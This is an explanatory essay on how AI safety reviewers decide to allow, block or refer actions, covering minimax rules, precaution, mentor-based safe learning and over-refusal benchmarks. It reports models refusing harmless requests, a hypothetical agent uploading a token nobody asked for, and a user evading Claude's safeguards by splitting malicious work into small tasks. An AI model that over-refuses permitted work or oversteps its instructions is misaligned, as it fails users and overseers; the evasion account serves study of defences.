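The developer should refer the upload, or block it if no reviewer is available. Under minimax regret, the developer instead picks the response whose largest regret is smallest. A response's regret is its loss minus the smallest loss possible in the same situation. Here the correct response always has zero loss, so every regret equals the figure in the table and the choice is the same.

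Minimax cost and minimax regret can disagree when some cost is unavoidable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway, or might fail. The example assigns a cost of 12 to the death of the lake and 5 to the chemical's effect on animals that drink the water. Adding the chemical has a maximum cost of 17 and doing nothing has a maximum cost of 12, so doing nothing is better under minimax cost. But doing nothing has a maximum regret of 7, if the chemical would have saved the lake, while adding it has a maximum regret of 5, so adding it is better under minimax regret. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. Hansson replies that precaution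 means avoiding the worst case.

The same disagreement appears in the token example if the developer accepts only that *p* is somewhere between 43% and 72%, the lowest and highest of the four estimates:

| Method | Allow | Block | Refer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at *p* = 43% | 43 | 1.14 | 1 | refer |
| Expected cost at *p* = 72% | 72 | 0.56 | 1 | block |
| Highest expected cost in the range | 72 | 1.14 | 1 | refer |
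| Highest regret in the range | 72 | 0.14 | 0.44 | block |
| Worst cost, *p* unknown | 100 | 2 | 1 | refer |

Every method rules out allowing the upload, and the difference between the other two responses is small. In a case like this, a developer should spend more effort on estimating the losses than on choosing a decision theory.

Minimax cost is a poor rule for routine actions. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. Since *r* is less than both *M* and *B*, an agent following minimax cost refers every action for review, at a total cost of 10,000, whereas allowing them all would cost 1,000. Economists have objected more generally that minimax makes sense only for someone with infinite risk aversion. Sunstein replies that this objection fails when there really are no probabilities, because risk aversion is an attitude to known odds. He accepts that it can hold under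 bounded uncertainty, for example if the probability of a terrible outcome is known to be between 0.02% and 0.05%. With the costs used here, allowing an action in that range has an expected cost of at most 0.05, a twentieth of the cost of a review.

### Precaution and its critics

When probabilities are unknown, regulators often apply a precautionary principle, which can be weak or strong. Under the weak version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The stronger version in the Wingspread Declaration of 1998 places the burden of proof on whoever proposes a risky activity.

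Under a weak principle, doubt about the candidate rules is no reason to let the token upload run, and either blocking or referral is permitted. A strong principle stops the upload until someone shows that it is safe. One advantage of the strong principle is that it gives people a reason to produce evidence. An engineer who wants the upload to go ahead will make sure that the session record shows their consent.

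Sunstein argued in 2003 that the weak version of the precautionary principle is a truism and the strong version is paralysing. Strict testing of new medicines protects patients from dangerous drugs, but it also delays drugs that would have saved lives. A stricter limit on arsenic may make public water so expensive that people switch to private wells that contain more arsenic. In such cases, a principle that forbids any step with a possible risk to health forbids both regulating and not regulating. He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks, since they care more about losses than about forgone gains and notice dangers that come easily to mind.

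This objection applies to automated reviewers too. Suppose an agent finds the engineer's token on a public website and proposes to revoke it without being asked. Revoking the token might break jobs that depend on it, but blocking the agent lets strangers keep using the token. A strong precautionary principle forbids both. Referral doesn't avoid the problem, because the token still works while the case awaits review. The same bias can affect how a developer sets *B*. A leaked token produces an incident report, but failed jobs and abandoned requests may leave no record, so the developer should measure them deliberately.

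Defenders reply that Sunstein is attacking a principle few people hold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most formulations apply only to severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually unequal. The philosopher Daniel Steel also requires consistency, meaning that a principle must not recommend against the very precaution it demands. "Stop anything that might do harm" fails this test, but "Stop anything that could plausibly expose a secret" passes it in both token examples. It blocks the upload, since a failed job exposes nothing, and it lets the agent revoke the leaked token. Steel also denies that weak principles are empty, because they rule out any decision procedure that leads to inaction when there is uncertainty. This constrains developers, since a system that abstains and then lets the action run violates it.

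Sunstein later defended two narrower principles. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006), he argues that regulators who don't know the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm should pay for an "option" to prevent it later, and that they should take special precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic. Holding the token upload preserves such an option, because nobody can undo a leak and the engineer can still upload the token tomorrow.

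Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, reaches a similar position by limiting minimax. He takes the first three of these conditions from John Rawls and adds the fourth:

1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably.
2. The decision-maker cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have unacceptable outcomes.
4. Those outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner illustrates the idea with a choice between two gambles with unknown odds. One gives either \$100 or a bullet, and the other gives either \$50 or a slap on the wrist. The chance of an extra \$50 is not worth risking the bullet. The token upload roughly fits the conditions if the engineer's job can wait and a stolen token could do unacceptable damage.

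Most real disputes are about the second condition. Sunstein objected in 2024 that if caution means giving up almost nothing, advising it is trivial, and that in real policy it usually means giving up a lot. He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what we would lose by choosing the cautious option. People can often answer both questions roughly without knowing any probabilities. He also remarks that two older examples of justified precaution, genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look badly out of date. A developer should therefore revisit its precautionary defaults as evidence arrives.

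A conservative default is a rule for acting under uncertainty, not a belief that the case is unsafe. Toxicologists often divide the dose found acceptable in animals by 100 to set a limit for people, without concluding that people are 100 times as sensitive. Likewise, a reviewer that blocks an upload by default has not established whether it was unsafe. The developer should log the upload as undecided and keep it out of the labelled examples, or the next classifier will be trained on the default as if it were evidence.

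### Why one threshold cannot serve every case

*M*, *B* and *r* vary greatly between kinds of request. If someone asks a chat assistant how a common door lock works, the answer might help a burglar a little, but it is easy to find elsewhere, so neither wrongly answering nor wrongly refusing would do much harm. Waiting for a human reviewer would be worse than a refusal, because the user would probably have looked it up by then. By contrast, wrongly deleting files that have no backup could destroy months of work, while a short delay for review rarely matters.

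In an emergency, a refusal can do the most damage. A parent whose child has just swallowed some painkillers may ask what dose is dangerous. The answer could also help someone plan a poisoning, but the child may die if it is withheld or delayed by a slow review. Gardiner's conditions aren't met here, because refusing, though it looks cautious, could also have an unacceptable outcome.

With illustrative costs for the three cases, the rule gives:

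| Case | *M* | *B* | *r* | Thresholds | Response at *p* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about a lock | 5 | 1 | 2 | block above 17%, never refer | block |
| Deleting files without a backup | 1,000 | 2 | 1 | allow below 0.1%, block above 50% | refer |
| Emergency medical question | 100 | 500 | 100 | block above 83%, never refer | allow |

The right response differs from case to case, even though each has a 30% chance of harm. If the developer blocked everything with a chance of harm above 50% and allowed the rest, the deletion would go ahead, with an average loss of 300. If it lowered the threshold to 20%, it would refuse to answer the parent, with an average loss of 350.

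Hendrickx and colleagues note that separate thresholds help when some mistakes are worse than others, but that setting them takes more data and computation. A common alternative is to recalibrate the classifier so that one threshold works everywhere, but that can't work here, because two actions with the same *p* can need different responses even when *p* is exactly right. A developer can instead estimate the three costs for each kind of action and calculate the thresholds from them. The estimates should reflect the circumstances as well as the command. If the files in the example had a recent backup, *M* might fall from 1,000 to 5, and the reviewer could allow the deletion whenever *p* was below 20%.

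## Asking for help when a mistake cannot be undone

A policy that minimises average loss allows an occasional missed harm if enough good decisions make up for it. But good decisions cannot make up for every loss. If an agent deletes the only copy of a customer database, faultless work the next day does not restore the data. Some learning theorists call any irreparable error a catastrophe, even if it affects only one patient or one company.

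Ordinary learning guarantees offer little protection against catastrophes. They usually limit regret, the difference between the reward a learner collects and the reward a good comparison policy (a rule that picks an action in each situation) would have collected. If regret is sublinear, it grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average regret per step approaches zero. The theory normally assumes that no single step can add much regret, so one disaster hardly affects the average.

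Many learning algorithms with performance guarantees try every action and keep what works. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) illustrates the danger with two environments. In the first, action *a* earns a reward of 1 at every step, but taking action *b* even once leads to a trap, where the reward is 0 forever. In the second, the two actions swap roles. A learner that doesn't know which environment it is in can't find out without risking the trap, so no algorithm does well in both. Theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming there are no traps or the environment resets after each attempt.

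### Small risks over many steps

Suppose an agent has a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step. Its chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Risk at each step | Chance of no catastrophe in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 90% |
| 0.001% | 99% |

An agent's total risk over all its steps has to approach zero, not just its average risk per step. If an agent that will take *T* steps has a risk of 1/√*T* at each one, the average risk approaches zero as *T* grows, but the expected number of dangerous failures grows as √*T*. With 10,000 steps, the risk at each step is 1%, and the agent is practically certain to cause a catastrophe.

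*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) presents a model built around this requirement. At step *t*, the agent sees a case *x*ₜ and chooses a response *y*ₜ, which for a safety reviewer would be to allow or block an action. The payoff *μ*ₜ(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

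The agent can also query a mentor, such as a security officer, who then responds in its place. The mentor follows a fixed policy π^m, which need not be the best one. The agent's regret is how much less likely it is than the mentor to avoid catastrophe:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

If the mentor has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run and the agent has a 97% chance, the regret is 0.02. The researchers want both the regret and the share of steps with a query to approach zero as *T* grows. The agent never sees the payoffs, because people can observe whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was, so it learns only from the mentor's responses.

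If blocking were always safe, a reviewer could meet the first goal by blocking everything. The goal is harder to meet when blocking an action and allowing it may both be dangerous, as with revoking a leaked token that other jobs still need.

### Borrowing an answer from a similar case

The agent also needs some way to know when to query. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's response to one case is nearly as safe in a similar case, which they call local generalisation. They represent each case as a point in a space with *n* dimensions and assume that, for some constant *L*,

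$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The left side is the difference in safety between the mentor's own response to *x* and the response the mentor gave to *x′*. The right side is proportional to the distance between the two cases. With *L* = 1 and a distance of 0.01, borrowing the response adds at most one percentage point of risk. The left side is zero if the mentor would respond to both cases the same way, so the assumption matters only when the responses would differ.

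Even with this assumption, limited help is not enough in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any algorithm that asks for help in a share of cases approaching zero, the worst-case regret approaches 1. This means that on some problems the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. This is true even if the cases are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

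The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into equal sections, and a coin toss for each section decides which of two responses is safe. The safe response has a payoff of 1 throughout the section. The other also has a payoff of 1 at the edges, but its payoff dips in the middle as far as local generalisation permits. Because both responses are safe at the edges, the answer in one section gives no information about the next. The agent therefore has to guess in any section it has never asked about.

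Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 100 queries, with *L* = 1. The agent makes no queries in at least 9,900 sections, so it responds wrongly about 495,000 times. Each wrong response has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and 1 in 40,000 on average. The agent therefore has about a 4 in a million chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

The number of sections must be well above the number of queries but well below the number of steps. With as many sections as steps, the dips would be so shallow that even an agent that was always wrong would have at least a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

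### Asking only about unfamiliar cases

This proof needs mentors whose policies can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The regret and the share of queries then both approach zero under either of two conditions:

- The class has a finite VC dimension, and the cases are not too concentrated in any small region.
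- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension. An adversary may then choose the cases.

The VC dimension is the largest number of cases that the policies in a class can label in every possible combination. It is three for the 18 rules in which each feature can only make an action worse, because S alone, D alone and U alone can have any combination of labels. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that even the best learner may have to make on the worst sequence of cases. It is at most four for the same 18 rules, because a learner that follows the majority of the remaining rules eliminates at least half of them with each mistake.

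Some simple classes meet only the first condition. Rules of the form "unsafe if the file is larger than *c*" have a VC dimension of one. If file size can take any value, their Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can always pick another size between the largest known safe file and the smallest known unsafe one.

The algorithm for two possible responses works as follows:

1. Replace the class with a finite list of policies that approximates it, and give each policy the same weight.
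2. At each step, query the mentor with a small fixed probability, even if the case looks familiar. Follow the answer and reduce the weight of every policy that disagrees with it.
3. If there was no such query, pick a policy at random, with heavier policies more likely, and see which response it proposes.
4. Among the stored cases in which the mentor gave that same response, find the one closest to the new case. If it is farther away than a set threshold, query the mentor, follow the answer and store the case.
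5. Otherwise, give the proposed response.

The random queries and weights come from Hedge, a standard learning algorithm, and limit how many mistakes the agent makes. The distance check in step 4 limits how dangerous each mistake can be. It uses only cases with the same response, so a similar action that the mentor blocked doesn't count as a precedent for allowing the new one.

With *n* = 1, *L* = 1 and a million steps, the theorem allows about 100 mistakes, each adding at most 0.01 percentage points of risk, for a total of 1%. The algorithm makes about 100,000 queries. These figures ignore constants and logarithms, so they only indicate the scale. The results get much worse in higher dimensions:

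| Dimensions (*n*) | Share of steps with a query | Limit on the added risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 37% | 14% |
| 10 | 72% | 52% |

Language models' numerical representations of text often have hundreds of dimensions. With that many dimensions, the guarantee would provide almost no information about a run of a million steps.

### When the nearest precedent misleads

The token upload shows how much the measure of distance matters. Suppose an engineer once asked the agent to copy a token to the internal cluster, and the mentor allowed it. That case has only S. The agent now proposes the same upload, but nobody has asked for it, so the new case has S and U. The mentor would block it because the upload has, say, a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe and blocking it has none.

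If the distance counts all three features, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, the two cases are 1 apart. Local generalisation holds for this pair if *L* is at least 0.05. The agent will ask the mentor for help if its threshold is below 1.

If the distance ignores whether anyone asked for the action, the two cases are 0 apart. Local generalisation requires the difference of 0.05 to be no greater than *L* × 0, so it fails for every *L*. The agent finds what looks like a perfect precedent for allowing the upload. If the policy it picked would also allow it, the upload goes ahead without a query.

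This mistake would be easy to make. A detector that compares only the text of commands would leave out U, because the command is the same in both cases and the request appears elsewhere in the session. Even including the whole session may not be enough. If one short sentence of permission changes the distance by only 0.01, *L* has to be at least 5, and the limit on the added risk rises in proportion.

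*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar problem with spots on X-rays. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks, but if the risk of cancer rises abruptly above 3 mm, a good representation should put them far apart, which it won't do if it treats size as an ordinary number. The agent doesn't have to know *L* or the representation itself, but it does need correct distances to the nearest stored cases. The paper compares this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has.

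A developer can test for the problem by taking pairs of past cases that reviewers treated differently and checking whether the detector places them close together. In the token example, this test would show that the detector has to represent permission separately. Adding every available detail would lead to unnecessary queries, because irrelevant details such as the time of day make familiar cases look new.

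### Actions that change what comes next

The first model compares the agent with the mentor on the same sequence of cases, which can hide a disaster. After an agent has deleted the backups, no response can restore them, so its later choices may look as good as the mentor's. The 2025 work instead compares two separate runs from the same starting point, one by the agent and one by the mentor. If only the agent falls into a trap, its regret keeps growing for the rest of the run. The agent also has to earn reward, so it can't succeed by blocking everything.

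Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and queries can still both be sublinear. The proof has three steps, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one:

1. Start with an ordinary learner that sees the correct answer at every step. Let it ask at random steps only, and learn from those answers.
2. Add the distance check, so that the agent queries the mentor about unfamiliar cases. The combined algorithm avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor.
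3. Show that this algorithm also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, without any further change.

The third step works because the agent never sees the payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on them. The guarantee therefore covers every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, including functions that give the chance of avoiding a particular set of situations, so the agent is not much more likely than the mentor to end up in any bad set of situations. It also mostly acts as the mentor would, so it earns a similar reward.

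Ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper bounds on the average regret and on the share of steps with a query both fall as *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)), where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is the dimension. Reducing both bounds to 10% takes 10,000 steps in one dimension and 10²² steps in ten. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, but they expect that an initial set of examples could reduce the number of queries significantly. A safety reviewer would normally have such examples, but the theorem doesn't use them.

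### Agents that consider many possible worlds

Another line of research avoids distances by using Bayesian agents, which assign probabilities to possible worlds and update them as evidence arrives. Kosoy's agent considers a finite list of worlds. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) and *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) allow an infinite list. All three require the true world to be on the list.

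| Work | What the mentor has to do | What the agent achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | Follow a fixed policy from a known, learnable class | Nearly matches the mentor's reward, at a known rate |
| Kosoy | Never enter a trap, and have some minimum chance of taking a best action | Approaches the best possible reward, at a known rate |
| Cohen and Hutter | Follow a policy on the agent's list | Eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's reward, and is probably never the first to cause a given new event |
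| Ebtekar and Cohen | Never cause the event in question | Nearly matches or exceeds the best mentor's reward, at a known rate, and is never the first to cause a simple new event |

Kosoy's agent picks one of its hypotheses at random and follows the best plan for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the mentor some chance of taking the same action. If so, the action is safe, because the mentor never enters traps. Otherwise the agent delegates to the mentor and learns from what the mentor does. This resembles the unanimity rule in KWIK learning, except that the hypotheses must agree that the mentor might take the action.

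The agent drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, so that it doesn't delegate forever because of one far-fetched hypothesis. This leaves a small risk that it drops the true one. Because the agent learns about rewards as well as learning from the mentor, it can become much better than a mentor who rarely takes the best action.

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent considers possible worlds, starting with the most probable, until the total probability it assigns them reaches a threshold *β*, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result among those worlds. It asks the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

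The safety proof imagines a twin for the true world. The twin is identical until some event *E* happens for the first time, after which every reward is zero. As long as *E* has never happened, no evidence can separate the two worlds, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps considering the twin and avoids causing *E*. If *w*ᴇ is the probability that the agent gives the twin at the start, then

$$P(\text{agent is the first to cause } E) \le \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

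With *w*ᴇ = 0.1%, the agent needs *β* = 99.999% to keep this risk below 1%. Nobody has to tell the agent what *E* is or that it is bad, but a program must be able to recognise *E* within the computational limits that define the agent's list of worlds.

Ebtekar and Cohen get a similar effect more simply. The true rewards are between 0 and 1, but their agent treats rewards as low as −*G* as possible, where *G* is a large number. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, it has far more to lose than to gain from trying anything new. It lets a mentor act whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or lower. With *G* = 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving −*G* forever is enough to make it defer. The agent also hands control to a mentor at random times, less often as time goes on, to learn strategies it would not try alone.

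The agent is never the first to cause *E* if *G* is at least 2^(*K*+*C*), where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises *E* and *C* is a constant. Each extra bit in *K* doubles the *G* required, so any practical *G* may be too small to cover events that only long programs can recognise.

Neither agent distinguishes good novelty from bad, so both may avoid harmless new methods as well as dangerous ones. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is also impossible to compute exactly, and Cohen and Hutter's is tractable only for very simple lists of worlds. Both agents are therefore more useful as designs to approximate than as software to run today.

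The token example is a little easier for these agents because they don't need a distance. If the mentor has copied a token to the cluster at an engineer's request, the event "a token reaches the cluster" has a precedent, but "a token reaches the cluster without a request" still has none, so a pessimistic enough agent would leave that step to the mentor. This works only if the agent's record shows whether anyone asked. Otherwise the two events look the same, and the Bayesian agent can make the same mistake as an agent that measures distances.

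### What the mentor has to provide

The safety guarantees are only as good as the mentor. If a security officer has a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step, an agent that matches the officer perfectly has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. For a 99% chance over a million steps, the mentor's average risk of catastrophe per step has to be about one in 100 million. This is a very high standard, though less demanding than it sounds because most wrong answers are not catastrophic. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

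Their mentor also has to answer before the agent acts and apply the same policy every time. The one-dimensional example requires about 100,000 consistent answers, which is unrealistic for people who get tired or disagree with their colleagues.

A mentor in the Bayesian models takes over and chooses an action, whereas an ordinary human reviewer usually sees the agent's proposal and approves or rejects it. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may avoid a danger without being able to recognise it. An engineer who would never think of putting a token on a shared cluster might still approve the upload when an agent proposes it. For high-risk actions, a developer could ask the engineer how they would do the task before showing them the proposal.

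Having several mentors adds a difficulty. Ebtekar and Cohen require that no mentor causes the catastrophe, even when one takes over from another or from the agent. Suppose one officer allows a token onto the cluster because only employees can read it, and another later opens the cluster to contractors without knowing about the token. Each decision may have been reasonable alone, but together they expose the token. Mentors therefore need a record of what has already happened as well as a description of the latest action.

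An agent with no mentor can still abstain. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can either abstain, for a reward of zero, or commit to a policy it already has. The reward for committing is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative, and similar cases have similar rewards. If the cases vary so widely that their average distance from familiar ones is infinite, an algorithm that always commits at the first step can have infinite expected regret.

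Liaw and Plaut's algorithm commits only in a region around familiar cases, and only where the evidence doesn't show that committing is harmful. Its regret is sublinear whenever the cases come independently from one fixed distribution. But if every case is far from anything familiar, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. A single attempt could be disastrous, and the agent learns nothing by abstaining, so its best option is always to abstain. This is a good policy only if abstaining is safe, which is usually true when the action is uploading a token but not when it is revoking a leaked one.

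## Forms a cautious response can take, and what each costs

There are usually ways to abstain other than refusing. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people perceive chat assistants' safeguards, includes three responses between a bare refusal and a full answer: explaining the refusal, redirecting the user, and answering part of the question. A system can also ask the user a question, check its answer before sending it, pass the request to a weaker model, or choose a reversible action. These responses suit different kinds of doubt, and all have drawbacks. The drawbacks are worth accepting only if plain refusal stops many harmless requests, so developers need to measure over-refusal.

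### How often models refuse harmless requests

A model's over-refusal rate is the share of safe prompts it refuses. Tests of over-refusal use safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, because almost any model will answer an obviously harmless question. XSTest has 250 handwritten safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. According to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), OR-Bench extended this approach to 80,000 safe prompts in ten categories.

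The rate means little by itself, since a model that answers everything has an over-refusal rate of zero. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, therefore measured both kinds of error in 21 models with downloadable weights. These models are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the pattern is still useful. The table shows five of the models on OR-Bench:

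| Model | Safe prompts refused | Harmful prompts given an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation (−0.03). Airavata refused two fifths of the safe prompts and still did far worse on the harmful ones than Qwen, which refused almost no safe prompts. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe. The models differ in how well they tell safe prompts from harmful ones, and a developer who makes one model more willing to answer without improving that ability will usually get more unsafe answers too. The figures in the last column are less certain than those in the middle one, because the two language models that judged the responses agreed closely about over-refusal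 but much less about harm.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports an August 2026 test of six commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets. The older over-refusal sets were close to saturated, so they can no longer distinguish such models. Jordan counted only the models' own refusals and logged blocks by the companies' classifiers separately. Both leave the user without an answer, so a developer should measure the whole system.

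Extra safeguards can bring back over-refusal. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It tested them on diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing it word by word. With two existing defences, the models refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and programming questions. But the same defences raised the refusal rate on XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, by 8 and 16 percentage points. A developer who tested them only on ordinary questions would have missed this increase.

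### Why harmless words trigger refusals

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks how to kill a Python process. The user wants to stop a computer program, but the question contains the phrase "how to kill a python". When developers train a model more strongly to refuse harmful prompts, it often also refuses more harmless prompts that resemble them.

As in the tank problem, if most of the training prompts with violent words are also harmful, "refuse violent words" and "refuse requests to hurt someone" both fit the examples, and the first rule is easier to learn. Researchers call the result lexical overfitting. Earlier research that Jordan reviews gives some evidence that refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's activations and that the model represents harmfulness separately, so it may refuse a request that it internally represents as harmless.

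The names of social groups can trigger refusals, just as violent words can. In Al Hasan and Biswas's tests, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of the benign prompts that mentioned Jewish people. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond when a user wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish.

Context that should make a request look safer can make a model more likely to refuse it. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found that small models refused more harmless requests when the prompt invoked legal authority, and it cites a cybersecurity study in which explicit authorisation also increased refusals. One possible reason is that people who try to trick models often claim to have permission, so the claim has become a warning sign.

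Telling a model to be more or less careful is unlikely to make it better at distinguishing safe requests from unsafe ones. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) separates this ability from how readily a model refuses, and finds that system prompts mostly change how readily it refuses. To improve the ability to distinguish requests, a developer needs training examples whose wording suggests the wrong intent, such as harmless questions about killing computer processes and harmful questions in polite language.

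### Asking a clarifying question

Asking a question helps when the person asked knows the missing fact, as the engineer does in the token example.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's written guidance on how its models should behave, the assistant should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking a question. According to the passage reproduced in *SpecEval* (2025), trivial questions waste the user's time, and it may be better to state an assumption that the user can correct. But a wrong assumption can also lead to something hard to reverse, such as a financial transaction or a text for the user's spouse that goes to an ex. The assistant should normally attempt the task unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious, the request is completely unclear, or the task is too difficult with the information available. The passage is about uncertainty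 over what the user wants, and it gives less guidance when the request is clear but the doubt is about what the user will do with the answer.

Models seldom ask for clarification. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could recognise an ambiguous question when told to look for ambiguity, but without that instruction they usually just answered it. Claude models asked most often, but only for about 5% of ambiguous questions. These were everyday questions, so the rate for risky requests may differ.

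Part of the problem may be that tests have rewarded direct answers. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) counts a clarifying question as an appropriate response when a request has both a legitimate and a harmful reading. Developers can also instruct the model to ask, and one instruction tested in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* limits questions to cases where the missing information would change whether the model should answer. This avoids pestering users whose requests are clear.

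A system that asks the user for clarification has to find the right question. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, trained a guard model to form the strongest harmless reading and the strongest harmful reading of a prompt and compare them. The model always chooses one reading, but a developer could instead have the system ask the user about the point on which the two differ. The approach works less well on unfamiliar material, though. On F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed harms and false alarms, one version reached 88 on test data like its training data and 70 on data from a different source.

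The main weakness of asking users about their purpose is that they can lie. Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask about a toxin wants to hurt someone. The assistant asks what the information is for, and 99% of the honest users and 90% of the dangerous ones give a harmless reason. After hearing such a reason, the assistant should lower its estimate of the chance that the user is dangerous from 0.10% to 0.09%. Asking therefore delays 999 honest people and barely changes the estimate. It would work much better if the assistant could check the answer, for example against a record of who owns the system that the user wants to test.

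A developer should also check that the model responds to information and not to persistence. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) tests this by comparing conversations in which a user explains a harmless purpose after a refusal with conversations in which the user only pushes back or rephrases the request. If a model complies equally often in both, the explanation made no difference.

### Answering the safe part

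An assistant that can't find out why someone is asking can sometimes give an answer that is acceptable whatever the reason. OpenAI calls this a safe completion. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the idea with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. One is phrased like an engineering exercise, and the other sounds slightly more suspicious. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered the first in full and refused the second. It had learned to judge the user's apparent intent, so rewording the request was enough to get the information.

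The newer method judges the output. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. It then rewards each response according to

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a detailed answer scores *h* = 1 and *s* = 0.2, a general one scores *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, and a bare refusal scores *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1. The rewards are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, so the model learns to give the general answer. OpenAI changed its policy to match. A question about the most effective methods of car thieves, for instance, may now get a broad overview of well-known techniques.

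The formula gives zero reward to both a severe violation and a completely useless refusal, which is a weakness when a severe mistake is possible. If a detailed answer would be either perfectly safe (*r* = 1) or a severe violation (*r* = 0), the model gets a higher average reward for giving it than for giving the general answer whenever the chance of a violation is below 40%. That threshold is far too high where a missed harm is much worse than an unhelpful answer. A developer could correct this by giving severe violations a negative reward.

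The published results are nevertheless good. Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise similar models, one with each method. Outside reviewers compared their responses to about 2,000 real prompts on illicit topics and rated 90% of the new model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. The reviewers found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. OpenAI's automated grader rated it safer on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. It was slightly less safe on clearly malicious requests, although the extra failures were probably mild.

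GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, also made mistakes that were less serious than o3's. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, 14.7% of its unsafe responses could have led to moderate or serious harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 is a better model in other ways, so the new training may not explain the whole difference.

A safe completion works only if someone knows which details are dangerous, so it offers little protection against an unfamiliar kind of harm. It can also fail when individually harmless answers are dangerous together. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an Iranian user who built surveillance software with Claude's help. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into small tasks that looked like ordinary web development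 and spread them over several sessions.

### Reviewing the answer as well as the request

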